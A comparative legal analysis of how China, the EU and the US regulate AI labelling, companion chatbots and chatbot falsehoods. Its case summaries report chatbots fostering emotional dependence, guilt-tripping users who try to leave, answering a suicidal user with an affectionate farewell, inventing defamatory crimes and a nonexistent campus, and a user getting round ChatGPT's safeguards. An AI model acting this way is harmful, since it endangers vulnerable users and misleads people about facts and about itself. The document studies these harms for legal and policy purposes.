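The first major enforcement action disclosed by the Chinese authorities came in February 2026, five months after the rules took effect. *China cracks down on unlabeled AI content on Weibo, Douyin* (Li, 2026) reports that platforms, on the regulator's orders, removed more than 13,000 accounts and 543,000 pieces of content over missing labels. The social media platform RedNote then announced that it would label undeclared AI posts itself and restrict their distribution (TMTPost, *RedNote to Restrict Distribution of Unmarked AI-Generated Content*, 2026). Because the Measures require only the label, RedNote's decision to restrict distribution as well suggests that platforms have learned to go beyond the rules.

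In April the regulator turned to companies that make AI tools, summoning the operators of three ByteDance products, including the video editor Jianying, known outside China as CapCut (Jiang, 2026, *China regulator flags AI labeling failures at ByteDance apps*). It ordered corrections, issued warnings and penalised the people responsible, but Reuters noted that the regulator gave no details of the penalties. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether the penalties meaningfully affected ByteDance.

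In July the Cyberspace Administration announced much larger figures, which cover more than labelling. It said the first phase of a campaign against AI abuses had dealt with more than 14,000 AI products and 26,000 accounts. Its notice, reprinted in ifeng's *中央网信办专项行动* (2026), lists poor labelling as one target alongside unfiled models, weak content filters and the poisoning of training data. The notice also reports that Huawei's app store now checks generative AI apps for both filing and labelling.

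The regulator's concern with labels extends beyond AI. Another notice from the same month deals with staged videos that their makers had not marked as fiction, such as one in which a Bentley driver rescues stranded newlyweds. In two months the main platforms removed 241,000 short videos and corrected or added labels about 1.275 million times, according to Xinhua's *中央网信办从严处置一批短视频内容标注不规范的账号和平台* (2026). If Wang had made his video without AI, using a borrowed Maybach and a made-up story, he might still have needed a label in China, but the labelling duty in the EU and California would not have applied.

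### Why California gave up on visible labels

The 2024 version of California's Act required large providers to offer users an optional visible label, but SB 1000 deleted that requirement. The bill's author, State Senator Josh Becker, argued that visible labels imply that unlabelled content is authentic, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1000* (2026). TechNet, an industry association, welcomed the change and called requirements for visible labels "unfeasible". The California Initiative for Technology & Democracy objected that visible labels are still the easiest way for consumers to find out where content came from.

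Becker's argument has some merit, because many AI tools will never label their output and viewers may trust anything without a warning. But it also applies to the system California kept. Once platforms start displaying hidden data in 2027, viewers could just as easily assume that a video without a notice is real. Until then, the objectors have the better case, since hardly anyone who watches a clip on a phone will upload it to a verification tool.

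The committee's analysis gives technological reasons for the change and does not mention free speech. Free-speech law does not explain the original choice well either, because in 2024 the same legislature was willing to require visible labels on election deepfakes. Federal courts blocked that requirement.

### Satire and art

In July 2024 Elon Musk shared a video in which an AI clone of Kamala Harris's voice called her a "diversity hire". That September California enacted AB 2839, which banned certain deceptive election content, and AB 2655, which required large platforms to remove or label some of it in the months before an election. The video's maker, Christopher Kohls, sued, and the court combined his case, *Kohls v. Bonta*, with suits by plaintiffs including the satirical website the Babylon Bee and Musk's company X Corp.

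AB 2839 allowed satire if it carried a disclosure in lettering as large as the largest other text in the video. In October 2024, Judge John Mendez blocked most of the law, finding that a label this large would have filled Kohls's whole screen and drowned out his message. In August 2025 he struck it down under the First Amendment. He also struck down AB 2655, but that ruling was about platforms rather than satire. He found that the law conflicted with Section 230, the federal statute that shields platforms from liability for much of what their users post.

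In June 2026, the Assembly committee still described both laws as blocked, but it reported no block on a third law, AB 2355, which requires disclosures in AI-altered campaign material. American courts have therefore not ruled out every visible label. A short notice on a candidate's own advertisement is much easier to defend than a banner across a parody.

Legal tradition clearly made a difference here. The legislature passed the two laws and the governor signed them, but a judge set them aside after satirists and platforms sued. Chinese courts have no power to set aside a national statute.

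The EU's legislators dealt with satire in the AI Act itself. The deployer of a deepfake in an evidently artistic, creative, satirical or fictional work must still disclose it, but only in a way that does not spoil the work. A professional satirist might put the notice in the closing credits or the description. This rule balances the viewer's interest in knowing against the artist's freedom of expression. Regulators will have to decide case by case what counts as "evidently" satirical, and the Harris video would be a hard case because it fooled some viewers and amused others.

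China's Measures contain no exception for satire or art, and a label does not make content acceptable. In September 2026 the Cyberspace Administration reported on the second phase of its campaign, in which officials and platforms had removed 5.61 million items and dealt with 49,000 accounts. Its examples include accounts that used AI to rework the classic novels *Journey to the West* and *Romance of the Three Kingdoms*, according to Xinhua's *中央网信办深入开展“清朗·整治AI应用乱象”专项行动第二阶段工作* (2026). The regulator objected that the videos overturned the characters' established images and invented vulgar plots to attract viewers. It did not mention missing labels in these cases, so proper labels would probably not have protected the accounts.

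California's Act exempts video games and, until 2029, systems that work mainly as assistive technology. Disability Rights California had pointed out that a person with motor neurone disease may speak through an AI voice, and that a label could misrepresent that person's own words as synthetic and reveal the disability. Satirists need no exception because the mark is hidden and does not disrupt their work.

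### What a common technical standard would change

The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group, has developed the obvious candidate for a common standard. Its format attaches a signed record of origin to a file so software can detect tampering. California's Act requires disclosures to work with widely recognised industry standards but does not name C2PA, according to TechInformed's *California AI Transparency Act becomes operative*.

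Piedmont Exedra's *California begins enforcing new transparency rules for AI-generated online content* reports that Becker described the shared start date of the California and EU rules as a product of unprecedented coordination between the two governments. In the California Senate's *California's Landmark AI Transparency Law Took Effect August 1* (2026), the experts who chaired the EU code's group on marking called the European rules "aligned" with California's. The rules do align on hidden marks, but they moved further apart on visible labels within two months, when SB 1000 took effect.

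Californian platforms only have to read data in widely adopted formats. If a Chinese tool records its hidden label in a format they do not recognise, the information will still be in the file when Wang's video reaches California, but no viewer will see it. A common standard would solve this problem. The three laws do not seem to prevent a company from putting all the required information in one record, which would be cheaper than maintaining three.

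The standard would help much less with files that have lost their marks. According to the committee's analysis, a screenshot or file compression can remove a watermark, which is a signal embedded in the image or sound. C2PA's metadata can also be removed, although the group's more durable version adds a watermark or fingerprint that software can use to find a stored copy of the record. A mark can also make a genuine video look fake if someone runs the video through an AI system that adds one.

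The three laws differ most when a mark is missing. No file format can settle how hard a platform should then look for signs of AI. Suppose Wang's friend records the Maybach video from a screen and reposts it as real. A Chinese platform that detects traces of AI must label the copy as suspected AI content, and the regulator may punish a platform that misses too many. Under California's law, a platform that finds no provenance data has nothing to display. In the EU, viewers would depend on the friend, who has no duty to label a personal post, or on whatever the platform does under the Digital Services Act.

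A common standard would give companies little reason to show the same visible label everywhere. ByteDance already offers its video editor under different names in China and abroad, so it can put a notice on the opening frame in China and leave it off in the United States.

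## Companion chatbots and users in distress

China, the EU and several American states all require companies to tell people when they are talking to an AI system. Han Kun Law Offices (2026), a Chinese law firm, calls this disclosure a minimum that all three now agree on. But disclosure does little to help users who already know their companion is a machine and have become attached to it anyway.

Suppose a lonely fifteen-year-old talks to a chatbot for hours every night. She calls it her boyfriend, stops seeing her friends and one evening tells it she wants to die. Chinese regulators object to the relationship itself. American courts would probably become involved only if she came to harm and her family sued. European rules on manipulation, personal data and defective products might each apply, but legislators wrote none of them mainly for companion chatbots.

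### Dependence as a harm in China

The Cyberspace Administration of China and four other departments issued the Interim Measures on anthropomorphic interaction services on 10 April 2026, effective 15 July. The law firm City-Yuwa (2026) provides a full Japanese translation. Article 2 covers services for the public in mainland China that imitate a person's character, thinking and way of communicating to provide continuing emotional interaction. It exempts customer service, question answering, work assistants, education and research if they involve no such interaction.

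A virtual boyfriend clearly falls within this definition. A homework helper that the girl confides in every night is a harder case, because the exemption depends on how the conversations develop. *China Is Worried About AI Companions. Here’s What It’s Doing About Them* (Singer and Sheehan, 2026) describes a test proposed by Hong Yanqing, a legal scholar on the standards committee TC260. A dialogue would count as emotional interaction if it met two of three conditions: the system is actively recognising emotions, the results affect its answers, and it replies in a "structured empathetic style". Under this test, the rules could start and stop applying to the homework helper within one evening.

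Article 8 prohibits providers from pleasing users excessively in ways that induce emotional dependence or addiction and damage their real relationships. It bans content that encourages suicide, and psychological manipulation that leads users into unreasonable decisions against their interests. It also bans subversion and "historical nihilism", the official term for challenging the Party's account of history, so companion chatbots have the same political limits as other chatbots. Article 10 prohibits providers from making it a goal of their service to replace social contact or induce dependence.

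When the girl registers, the provider must ask for her age and the details of a guardian or emergency contact (Article 12). If she shows extreme emotion, the chatbot must promptly try to calm her and encourage her to seek help. Once she clearly indicates that she may kill herself, the provider must intervene and contact her guardian without delay (Article 13).

Article 14 bans virtual partners and relatives for everyone under 18, so she should not have had a virtual boyfriend. Children under 14 need a parent's consent for any other service of this kind. Providers must identify minors and switch them to a special mode that lets parents receive risk alerts, see a summary of their child's use, block particular characters and limit spending.

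Adults get some protection too. Providers must give users a reminder about time after every two hours of continuous use, and must display a prominent notice that AI is generating the conversation if users show signs of excessive dependence (Article 18). If a user asks to leave, the provider must stop promptly and may not prolong the exchange (Article 19).

The company must assess its own service and report to the provincial internet regulator when it launches the service or adds a companion feature, when new technology changes the service significantly, and when it reaches a million registered users or 100,000 monthly users (Article 22). The report covers subjects such as how the company identifies users in crisis, how old its users are and how long they use the service. Just Security's *China's First AI Companion Rules Draw a New Line* (2026) points out that emotional dependence is not a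 separate heading. A company could therefore describe its pop-up reminders in detail without measuring how many of its users had become dependent.

Fines under China's rules are small. Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) puts the maximum at 200,000 yuan, or about $30,000, for violations that harm someone's life or health where other laws set no penalty. Regulators can also order a company to stop the service, and app stores must refuse or remove apps that break the rules. These measures would worry a large company much more than the fine.

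### From the December draft to the April text

The Cyberspace Administration published a draft on 27 December 2025. The final text was narrower in scope and dropped some of the draft's most demanding duties, but it was stricter about children.

| Subject | December draft | Final Measures |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Any human-like product that interacts emotionally with users | Continuing emotional interaction only, with listed exemptions |
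| Monitoring | Assess users' emotions and degree of dependence | Identify safety risks, and act on distress or dependence once found |
| User who mentions suicide | A human takes over the conversation | Provider intervenes, for example by offering assistance |
| User who presents a serious safety risk | Restrict the user's service and report to the authorities | No equivalent duty to report |
| Training on conversations | Separate consent for all interaction data | Separate consent for sensitive personal information |
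| Minors | Companionship allowed with a guardian's consent | Virtual partners and relatives banned |
| Older people | No imitation of their relatives | Warnings and guidance instead of a ban |
| Fines of its own | None | Up to 200,000 yuan |

Most of the changes made compliance cheaper, as in 2023. Singer and Sheehan had predicted in February that the government would soften the rule on training data, because almost all Chinese developers train their models on conversations with users. The planning ministry also joined the Cyberspace Administration in signing the rules, as it had with the generative AI rules. But commercial interests do not explain the ban on virtual partners for minors, because the draft had allowed companies to offer them with parental consent and the ban closed that market.

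The human takeover had problems besides its cost. Singer and Sheehan cite the scholar Jeremy Daum, who warned that a crisis could get worse if a stranger suddenly joined a conversation the user thought was private. The final version avoids this but still requires the provider to alert someone outside the conversation.

### The shutdowns of July 2026

China's two most popular AI apps are ByteDance's Doubao and Alibaba's Qwen, which had about 345 million and 166 million monthly users in March 2026. In early July both companies announced that they would close the feature that let users create their own AI characters. Tencent had already closed the version in its Yuanbao app on 30 June. The Measures allow companions for adults, so the companies went further than required, probably because they could not be sure which characters regulators would accept.

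ABC News' *Chinese users of AI companions bereft after government tightens regulations* (2026), an Associated Press story, describes how the regulations affected Li Linlin, a 24-year-old who had exchanged about 700,000 words with her AI boyfriend over two years. She cried for days and compared the experience to parents forcing a couple apart. Another woman repeated a common suspicion that the government wanted women to have real relationships and more children. The text of the regulations gives this theory little support because it allows adults to have virtual partners, but it does not rule out such a motive.

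ByteDance directed Doubao's users to Maoxiang, an app it had built for chatting with characters. According to Just Security, Maoxiang's minor mode offers only four characters, three of them teachers or tutors and one a homework helper. Its privacy policy of 15 July provided only that the app "may" require age verification. China's real-name registration system should make age checks easier than in Europe or America, but the fifteen-year-old could still sign up with her mother's phone number.

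The Measures also identify vulnerable people mainly by age. Dong and Wang (2026), writing in a journal of Sun Yat-sen University, criticise this as too simple and propose that regulators also consider a user's mental state. A depressed 24-year-old may need more protection than a contented 70-year-old. However, a company would have to find out which of its users were depressed before it could give them that protection.

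### *Garcia* and the question of whether a chatbot is a product

Sewell Setzer III, a boy in Florida, began using Character.AI, an app for talking to invented characters, soon after he turned 14 in April 2023. He died by suicide in February 2024. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the app's developer, Character Technologies, along with its founders and Google. The complaint alleged that the chatbot "misrepresents itself as a real person" and as a lover, according to Law360's *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide*.

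Her lawyers relied on long-established tort theories. A company is liable for defective design if the way it built a product made the product unreasonably dangerous, for example by leaving out an age check. It is liable for failure to warn if it did not tell users or parents about risks it should have disclosed. Both claims rest on strict liability, so unlike her negligence claim, they do not in principle require proof of carelessness, but they apply only to products.

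In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway let most of the case go ahead. She treated Character.AI as a product for claims that arose from defects in the app "rather than ideas or expressions within the app". This distinction is easy to apply to a missing age check but much harder to apply to a model that its developer trained to be affectionate, because the affection is a design choice that users experience entirely as words.

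The defendants also argued that the First Amendment protected the chatbot's output. Conway was "not prepared" to hold that the output was speech "at this stage", according to the Free Speech Center, but she accepted that the company could invoke its users' right to receive speech. She dismissed the claim for intentional infliction of emotional distress, as Futurism reported, but allowed Garcia to pursue Google for its alleged part in developing the technology.

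Free-speech advocates thought Conway had dealt with the constitutional question too quickly. FIRE's *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc* argues that the First Amendment has blocked similar claims against other media for decades. In 1988, for instance, a California appeals court rejected a suit by parents who blamed an Ozzy Osbourne song for their son's suicide. AEI's *Is Chatbot Output Speech?* (2025) also treats the ruling as a mistake. A song, unlike a chatbot, cannot respond to what a listener says about killing himself, which weakens the comparison, but the earlier case still shows how unusual Conway's approach was.

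An early ruling by one trial judge does not bind other courts, and a defendant in federal court usually cannot appeal such a ruling immediately. Singer and Sheehan reported in February 2026 that the parties had recently settled, so no jury decided whether the app was defective or whether it caused Setzer's death.

### *Raine* and the cases against OpenAI

Adam Raine, a sixteen-year-old in California, died in April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. In August his parents sued OpenAI for wrongful death, strict product liability and negligence, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025). They argue that ChatGPT was less safe than an ordinary customer would expect, a standard test for defective design. They also allege that OpenAI already had technology that blocked requests for copyrighted material and chose not to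 use it for conversations about self-harm. This allegation fits Conway's distinction well because it concerns a missing safeguard rather than an opinion.

OpenAI denied responsibility in its answer to the suit. It said that ChatGPT had told Raine more than 100 times to seek help, and that he had broken the company's terms of use by getting around its safeguards. If the case reaches trial, the jury may have to decide how much a company must do after its chatbot has repeatedly advised a user to seek help without effect.

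The Superior Court of California (2026) considered a petition to coordinate *Raine* with similar suits. Twelve cases had joined the group by June, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026). In their motion, the plaintiffs discussed eight of them, five of which concerned deaths. Two of the people who died were minors, aged 16 and 17, and three were adults, aged 23, 26 and 48. In four of the eight cases, the plaintiffs also alleged negligence per se, the doctrine that breaking a safety statute can itself establish a lack of reasonable care.

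One of the adults was Zane Shamblin, aged 23. On the morning of his death, he indicated to ChatGPT that it was time to end his life. *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026) quotes the reply, an affectionate farewell that told him he "did good". A jury would probably find those words more disturbing than any missing safeguard, but they are also the part of the case OpenAI can most easily describe as speech.

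The cases are moving slowly. In August 2026 Judge Ethan Schulman was still appointing the plaintiffs' lead lawyers, according to MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026). Tech Justice Law (2026), which represents some of the families, announced three more suits in October, one over the death of a fifteen-year-old.

Companies have changed their products before any verdict. OpenAI published plans for better safeguards on the day the Raines sued. Just Security reports that the company may now alert parents with linked accounts when a teenager is in acute distress, and in rare cases the police. Character.AI announced in October 2025 that it would stop open-ended chats for users under 18, six months before China issued its ban on virtual partners for minors. Besides the lawsuits, bad publicity and pressure from politicians probably contributed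 to these changes.

### California's SB 243

California's legislature responded with SB 243, which Governor Newsom signed in October 2025. It applies to chatbots that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over many conversations. Operators must disclose that the chatbot is an AI system if a reasonable person could be misled into thinking it is human. They must also maintain a protocol for preventing content about suicide and self-harm, and publish its details. The protocol must include referring users at risk to crisis services.

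When the company knows a user is a minor, it must also take measures against sexually explicit material and remind the user every three hours to take a break. These duties would not apply if the fifteen-year-old had told the app she was 19 and the company had no reason to doubt it. The act also does not require the company to contact her parents.

Users injured by a violation can sue for their actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater. The act also gives plaintiffs specific requirements to cite in a negligence case. A family suing over a death in 2026 could argue that the operator had no working protocol, instead of asking a jury to work out for itself what reasonable care required.

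Singer and Sheehan think the Chinese rules may resemble SB 243 because Chinese policy specialists follow American legislation closely and adapt what they find useful. They also report that Chinese discussions of the subject frequently cite the Character.AI case. The Chinese government seems to have written its rules partly in response to deaths in the United States, where Congress had still not passed an equivalent law. The Federal Trade Commission, the consumer protection agency, demanded information on companion chatbots from seven companies in September 2025, but almost a year later it had produced no rule, settlement or enforcement action.

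### Manipulation, data and defective products in the EU

The AI Act's disclosure duty for chatbots has applied since 2 August 2026 (Duball, *China's regulation on AI companions takes force*). Two of the Act's bans, in force since February 2025, are more relevant to the girl's case. Article 5 prohibits AI systems that use purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort a person's behaviour, and systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability or social or economic situation. Both bans cover effects as well as aims, so a regulator does not have to prove that the company intended the result.

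Each ban applies only if the system materially distorts behaviour in a way that causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. A companion that kept the girl awake night after night by begging her not to leave whenever she said goodbye might meet that test. One that was merely patient and always available probably would not, even if she became just as dependent on it. The maximum fine is €35 million or 7 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Han Kun reports that some members of the European Parliament want to add companions to the high-risk category.

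Italy's data protection authority acted first, under a law that does not mention chatbots. In February 2023 it ordered Luka, the American developer of the companion app Replika, to stop processing Italian users' data. The authority was worried about children and emotionally fragile people. Replika's terms excluded minors, but the app asked new users only for a name, an email address and a gender.

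In 2025 Italy's data protection authority fined Luka, the company behind Replika, €5 million under the General Data Protection Regulation. It found that Luka had not identified a proper legal basis for processing users' data, had given users inadequate information and had no effective age checks. The authority did not have to prove that Replika had injured a user. But data protection law gives it little basis to act when an adult understands how the app uses her data, agrees to that use and becomes dependent on the app.

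If the girl became ill or died, her family could seek compensation under the revised Product Liability Directive. It applies to products put on the market after 9 December 2026 and expressly includes software, whether people install it or use it online. The manufacturer is liable for damage caused by a defect even if it took reasonable care. Damage includes "medically recognised" harm to psychological health, so a diagnosed depressive illness could qualify, but loneliness or unhappiness could not. Dependence would count only if doctors recognised it as a medical condition.

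A product is defective if it lacks the safety that a person is entitled to expect or that the law requires. This is close to the Raines' argument about ordinary customers, because European legislators drew partly on American strict liability when they wrote the first directive in 1985. The revised directive also makes it easier for claimants to prove a defect. A court can order the company to disclose evidence and, if the company refuses, presume that the product was defective. This is a significant change because Europe has no general equivalent of American pre-trial discovery, which lets each side demand the other's documents.

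Claims under the Directive may face the same difficulty as *Garcia*. Under one of its recitals, information, including the content of digital files such as e-books, does not count as a product. In 2021 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that printing dangerously wrong health advice did not make a newspaper a defective product. A company could argue that its chatbot's messages are information too. The family would reply that the software that generated the messages was unsafe, and national courts will have to choose between these arguments.

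### Who acts, and over what

| Law | Harm | Who acts | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| China's Measures | Dependence, manipulation, risk of suicide | Internet regulators and app stores | Before launch and during use |
| American tort law | Death or injury | The family, then a jury | After the harm |
| SB 243 | Injury from a missing disclosure or safeguard | The injured user | After the injury |
| AI Act, Article 5 | Manipulation or exploitation likely to cause significant harm | AI Office or national authorities | During use, before or after harm |
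| EU data protection law | Unlawful use of personal data | National data authorities | During use, without proof of injury |
| Product Liability Directive | Death, physical injury or medically recognised psychological harm | The injured person or relatives, then a judge | After the harm |

Legal tradition does more to explain who acts than what counts as harm. American families go to court because tort law already allowed them to sue. Italy had a data protection authority that could stop an app, and Beijing had a filing system and years of experience in limiting how long children play video games. But American legislators are starting to regulate the techniques that create dependence. Laws in Washington and Oregon, both due to take effect on 1 January 2027, restrict the use of reward loops and messages that simulate abandonment with minors.

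### Whether the United States should learn from China

Just Security argues that American lawmakers should treat emotional dependence as a risk in its own right, for adults as well as children, preferably in a federal law about product design. It argues against copying the Chinese system. The OpenAI cases support its point about adults, because a law that protected only minors would not have covered three of the five people who died.

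There is much less evidence that China's method works. The Measures had been in force for only a few weeks when Just Security published its article, which describes the rollout as confusing and uneven. The largest platforms removed their characters while smaller apps kept operating. Users who moved to those apps may now have less protection than before.

Privacy is a more serious objection, because a company cannot detect dependence without watching for it. Garcia (2025) complained in her Senate testimony that chatbots' memory "captures a psychiatric profile of our kids". A provider that followed Article 18 diligently would need something similar for every user. The provider would also hold the name of someone to call, and calling that person could endanger a girl whose distress began with her father's violence. Legal Affairs Reference's *Using Institutional Safeguards to Prevent the Risks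 of Artificial Intimacy* (2026) quotes a Chinese specialist, Xin Yanyan, who considers the balance between protection and users' autonomy a continuing question for the Measures. OpenAI already makes some of these calls in the United States under its own policy, so declining to copy China would not remove the problem.

A ban on "excessively catering" to adults would also raise a First Amendment question. It would punish a company for how warmly its chatbot talks, and courts would probably treat that as a restriction on speech unless they extended Conway's reasoning considerably. Li Linlin's 700,000 words illustrate the users' right to receive speech that Conway recognised.

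Article 19, which requires the service to stop when the user asks to leave, avoids most of these difficulties. Xin cites research outside China which found that some chatbots make users feel guilty when they try to end a conversation. A company can obey a rule against this without diagnosing anybody or storing a parent's phone number, and a court could more easily see the rule as regulating how users exit a chatbot than as regulating the opinions it expresses. However, the rule would help the fifteen-year-old only when she wanted to stop.

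## Court cases over false statements by chatbots

No AI statute in China, the EU or the United States limits how often a chatbot may state something false about a person or an institution. China's 2023 Measures require only "effective measures" to improve accuracy. The AI Act's accuracy requirement applies to high-risk systems, and the American frontier laws deal with catastrophes. When someone complains about an invented fact, judges and data protection authorities have to decide how much error is acceptable, mostly under laws older than chatbots.

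### The Hangzhou decision

On 29 June 2025, a man surnamed Liang asked a Chinese chatbot about applying to a university, and its answer described a campus that did not exist. When Liang corrected it, the chatbot repeated that the campus was real and offered him 100,000 yuan if it was wrong. After he gave it the admissions information from the university's website, it acknowledged the error and suggested that he sue at the Hangzhou Internet Court. Liang sued there for 9,999 yuan.

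The court dismissed his claim. CTILS's *Chinese AI Service Provider Found Not Liable for Generating AI “Hallucinations”* (2026), an article by lawyers at King & Wood Mallesons, dates the decision to December 2025 and cites the court's notice of 29 December, but Gowling WLG, another law firm, dates it to January 2026. The full judgment was still unpublished in February, and the most detailed public summary comes from People's Court Daily, the newspaper of China's highest court.

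Liang argued that the chatbot's offer was binding. The court ruled that only people and organisations can make a binding declaration under Chinese law, and that a chatbot cannot serve as a company's agent or messenger. The company had not used the chatbot to convey its own offer and had never indicated that it would honour the chatbot's promises. The court also thought that people could not yet reasonably rely on a randomly generated promise. A shop that deliberately used a chatbot to quote prices would have a much weaker defence.

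For the false information itself, the court had to choose between product liability, which applies even to a careful producer, and the general rule in Article 1165 of the Civil Code, which requires fault. It chose the general rule because the 2023 Measures treat generative AI as a service, and gave four reasons:

- A general chatbot has no specific purpose against which anyone could inspect its quality.
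- The information it generates is not normally highly dangerous.
- The provider cannot sufficiently foresee or control each answer.
- Liability without fault might hold back the AI industry.

The last reason is industrial policy, and the court was open about it. Xiao Wan, who heads the court's cross-border trade division, warned in a comment printed with the report that heavy liability at this stage could have a "chilling effect" on innovation. Seven months earlier, the American judge in *Garcia* had treated a chatbot app as a product, but only for claims about design defects rather than wrong information.

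To decide whether the company was at fault, the court described three duties. A provider must review strictly for content that the law prohibits. It must warn users prominently that answers may be wrong, with more specific warnings when a question involves someone's safety or property. It must also use industry-standard technical measures, such as retrieval-augmented generation, in which the system looks up documents before it answers. Services for health, counselling or emotional companionship must meet a higher standard.

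Cheng Xiao, a law professor at Tsinghua University, interprets the first duty to mean that a provider is at fault as soon as its chatbot generates illegal content, however hard it tried to prevent this. For ordinary accuracy, the provider only has to make a reasonable effort. Under this interpretation, a company would automatically be at fault if its chatbot made a prohibited political statement, but not if it invented a campus.

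The company had put warnings on its welcome page, in its user agreement and on the chat screen, and it used retrieval. According to CTILS, the court also counted the company's completed filing as evidence of care. That was generous, because the safety test for a filing has little to do with whether a chatbot gives accurate answers about facts such as the locations of a university's campuses.

Liang also produced no proof of any loss. He claimed that he had missed a chance to apply and had spent money checking the facts and pursuing the case. Because these losses were purely economic and did not involve a violated right, such as a right to property or reputation, he had to show that the company had broken a duty of care. The court found that the false answer had not materially affected his decision. Neither side appealed.

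The softening of the Measures in 2023 helped the company. If the final version had kept the April draft's rule on true output, Liang could have cited it as a duty the company had broken, but the court applied the final wording.

The decision offers less guidance on defamation by chatbots, because reputation is a protected right and not just an economic interest. Zhu (2026), in *The Study on Infringement Liability for AI-Generated Incorrect Personal Information*, proposes a stricter rule for incorrect personal information. A company facing liability as a processor of that information would have to prove it was not at fault.

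### *Walters v. OpenAI*

Someone who sues for defamation in the United States must show publication, meaning that the false statement reached at least one other person, and fault by the defendant. A private person usually has to show negligence. A public figure has to prove "actual malice", meaning that the defendant knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was.

The journalist Frederick Riehl asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit involving the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun-rights group whose board he sat on. The summary falsely stated that Mark Walters, a radio host, had been accused of embezzling the foundation's money. Riehl found within 90 minutes that ChatGPT had made this up. Walters sued OpenAI in Georgia.

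OpenAI first argued that ChatGPT's output had not been published. According to Knowing Machines' *Walters v. OpenAI*, the company called ChatGPT "a private drafting tool" and pointed to terms of use that make the user the owner of the output. If courts accepted this argument, a chatbot could give a million people the same false statement in separate conversations, and none of it would count as publication. The court let the case continue, and its final judgment rested on other grounds.

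In May 2025 the court ruled for OpenAI without a trial, in an order that Goldman quotes at length in *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*. The court gave three independent reasons. The first was that a reasonable reader in Riehl's position would not have taken the output as fact. He had seen repeated warnings, and he knew from experience that ChatGPT produced "flat-out fictional responses" and that its data ended before the lawsuit began.

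Walters also failed to prove fault. He argued that OpenAI was negligent to release a chatbot that it knew would produce false statements. The court replied that this standard would amount to strict liability, because no amount of care could protect a developer. Walters offered no evidence of what a reasonable publisher would have done differently, and did not rebut OpenAI's expert, who called its efforts to reduce errors "industry-leading". As a public figure, he also had to prove actual malice, and could not. He admitted that he had suffered no damage.

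Goldman considers the claim so weak that the ruling teaches little. He points out that if general disclaimers are enough to defeat liability, plaintiffs will win no more lawsuits of this kind. He also notes that a company as large as OpenAI more or less sets the industry standard by which the court judged it. The Hangzhou court's third duty has the same problem. Tedone (2026), in *What Walters v OpenAI tells us about AI hallucinations and defamation liability*, doubts that warnings will remain effective as people come to trust chatbots more. That seems right, since the court in *Walters* relied heavily on one unusually sceptical reader.

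### *Starbuck v. Google*

The activist Robby Starbuck sued Google in October 2025 over 22 outputs from its AI products, including claims that he had sexually assaulted women, had a criminal record and had taken part in the Capitol riot of January 2021. In July 2026 a Delaware judge refused to dismiss the case, *Starbuck v. Google LLC* (Adams, 2026). At this stage the judge had to accept the allegations as true and decide only whether Starbuck could conceivably win.

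Google argued that Starbuck had not identified anyone who read the statements. He had alleged that two people asked him about statements they got from Google's AI, and that the AI had generated a message saying it gave false information about him to 2,843,917 users. Google objected that Starbuck was asking the court to believe an AI he called a habitual liar. Adams accepted the figure for the time being because she could not rule out that the system kept such a count. A language model ordinarily has no record of its output to other users, so the number is probably also made up. Starbuck's lawyer conceded that the names of the two people would eventually be needed.

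Starbuck has stronger evidence of fault than Walters, who had no comparable evidence that anyone at OpenAI knew about the false statement in advance. Starbuck complained publicly to Google about its earlier chatbot, Bard, in December 2023, and a Google employee corresponded with him. He then wrote to the company in July and August 2025, and all 22 outputs came after those letters. If he identified the false statements in the letters and the responsible staff did nothing, a jury could infer actual malice. He will have to prove by clear and convincing evidence that particular people at Google acted with actual malice.

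Google also relied on its disclaimers and on *Walters*. Adams declined to consider the disclaimers until there was evidence of what users had seen. She distinguished *Walters* because the Georgia court had ruled after both sides had gathered evidence, and because Delaware law does not require a reader to have believed the statement.

### Whether Section 230 applies

Most of these suits would end at once if Section 230, the federal law that protects platforms from liability for other people's content, covered chatbots. Google did not raise it among its three arguments for dismissal in *Starbuck*, and the *Walters* judgment did not depend on it.

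Volokh and Bambauer argue in *Can AI Libel You?* that Section 230 does not protect AI-generated content. Baughman, who is Starbuck's lawyer, takes the same view in *Defamation by chatbot*. Their position fits the statute's wording, since no third party wrote the accusations against Starbuck. A company would have a better argument for protection if its chatbot had accurately repeated a false newspaper story. One trial court has moved toward Volokh and Bambauer's view. In *Bouck*, it let claims against a platform proceed on the theory that the platform's generative AI tools could make it a "creator" of unlawful content, according to Katten's *Kattison Avenue Newsletter* (2026). That ruling does not bind other courts.

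### The complaint over an invented murder conviction

Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian with no public profile, asked ChatGPT who he was. It generated a false story that he had murdered two of his sons, tried to kill the third and received a 21-year sentence. The story included his real home town and number of children. In March 2025 the Vienna privacy group noyb (2025) complained on his behalf to Norway's data protection authority. Norway is outside the EU but applies the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR).

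Article 5(1)(d) of the GDPR requires companies to keep personal data accurate and to take "every reasonable" step to erase or correct errors without delay. The GDPR also requires the company to be able to show that it complies. Holmen does not have to prove publication, malice or loss. As far as the complaint shows, only he saw the output, so an American defamation claim would fail immediately for lack of publication.

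OpenAI's terms warn that output "may not always be accurate". Such warnings helped the company in *Walters*, but noyb treats this one as an admission that ChatGPT cannot meet the accuracy principle. The group asked the authority to order OpenAI to delete the output and fine-tune the model, and suggested a fine. According to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Norway*, fines under the GDPR can reach 4 percent of worldwide turnover.

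"Every reasonable step" is a standard of effort, so OpenAI could reply, as it did in Georgia, that it does what is technically possible. Noyb does not resolve this difficulty, and it accepts in its complaint that a newer version with web search is less likely to repeat the story.

There is no ruling yet on noyb's complaint against OpenAI. A year and eight months after filing the complaint, noyb still listed it as pending. The group had argued that Norway should handle the case because OpenAI's Irish office was "pro forma", and it accused the Irish regulator of offering "protection by inaction". The Irish regulator still took the lead, and had done so by June 2025.

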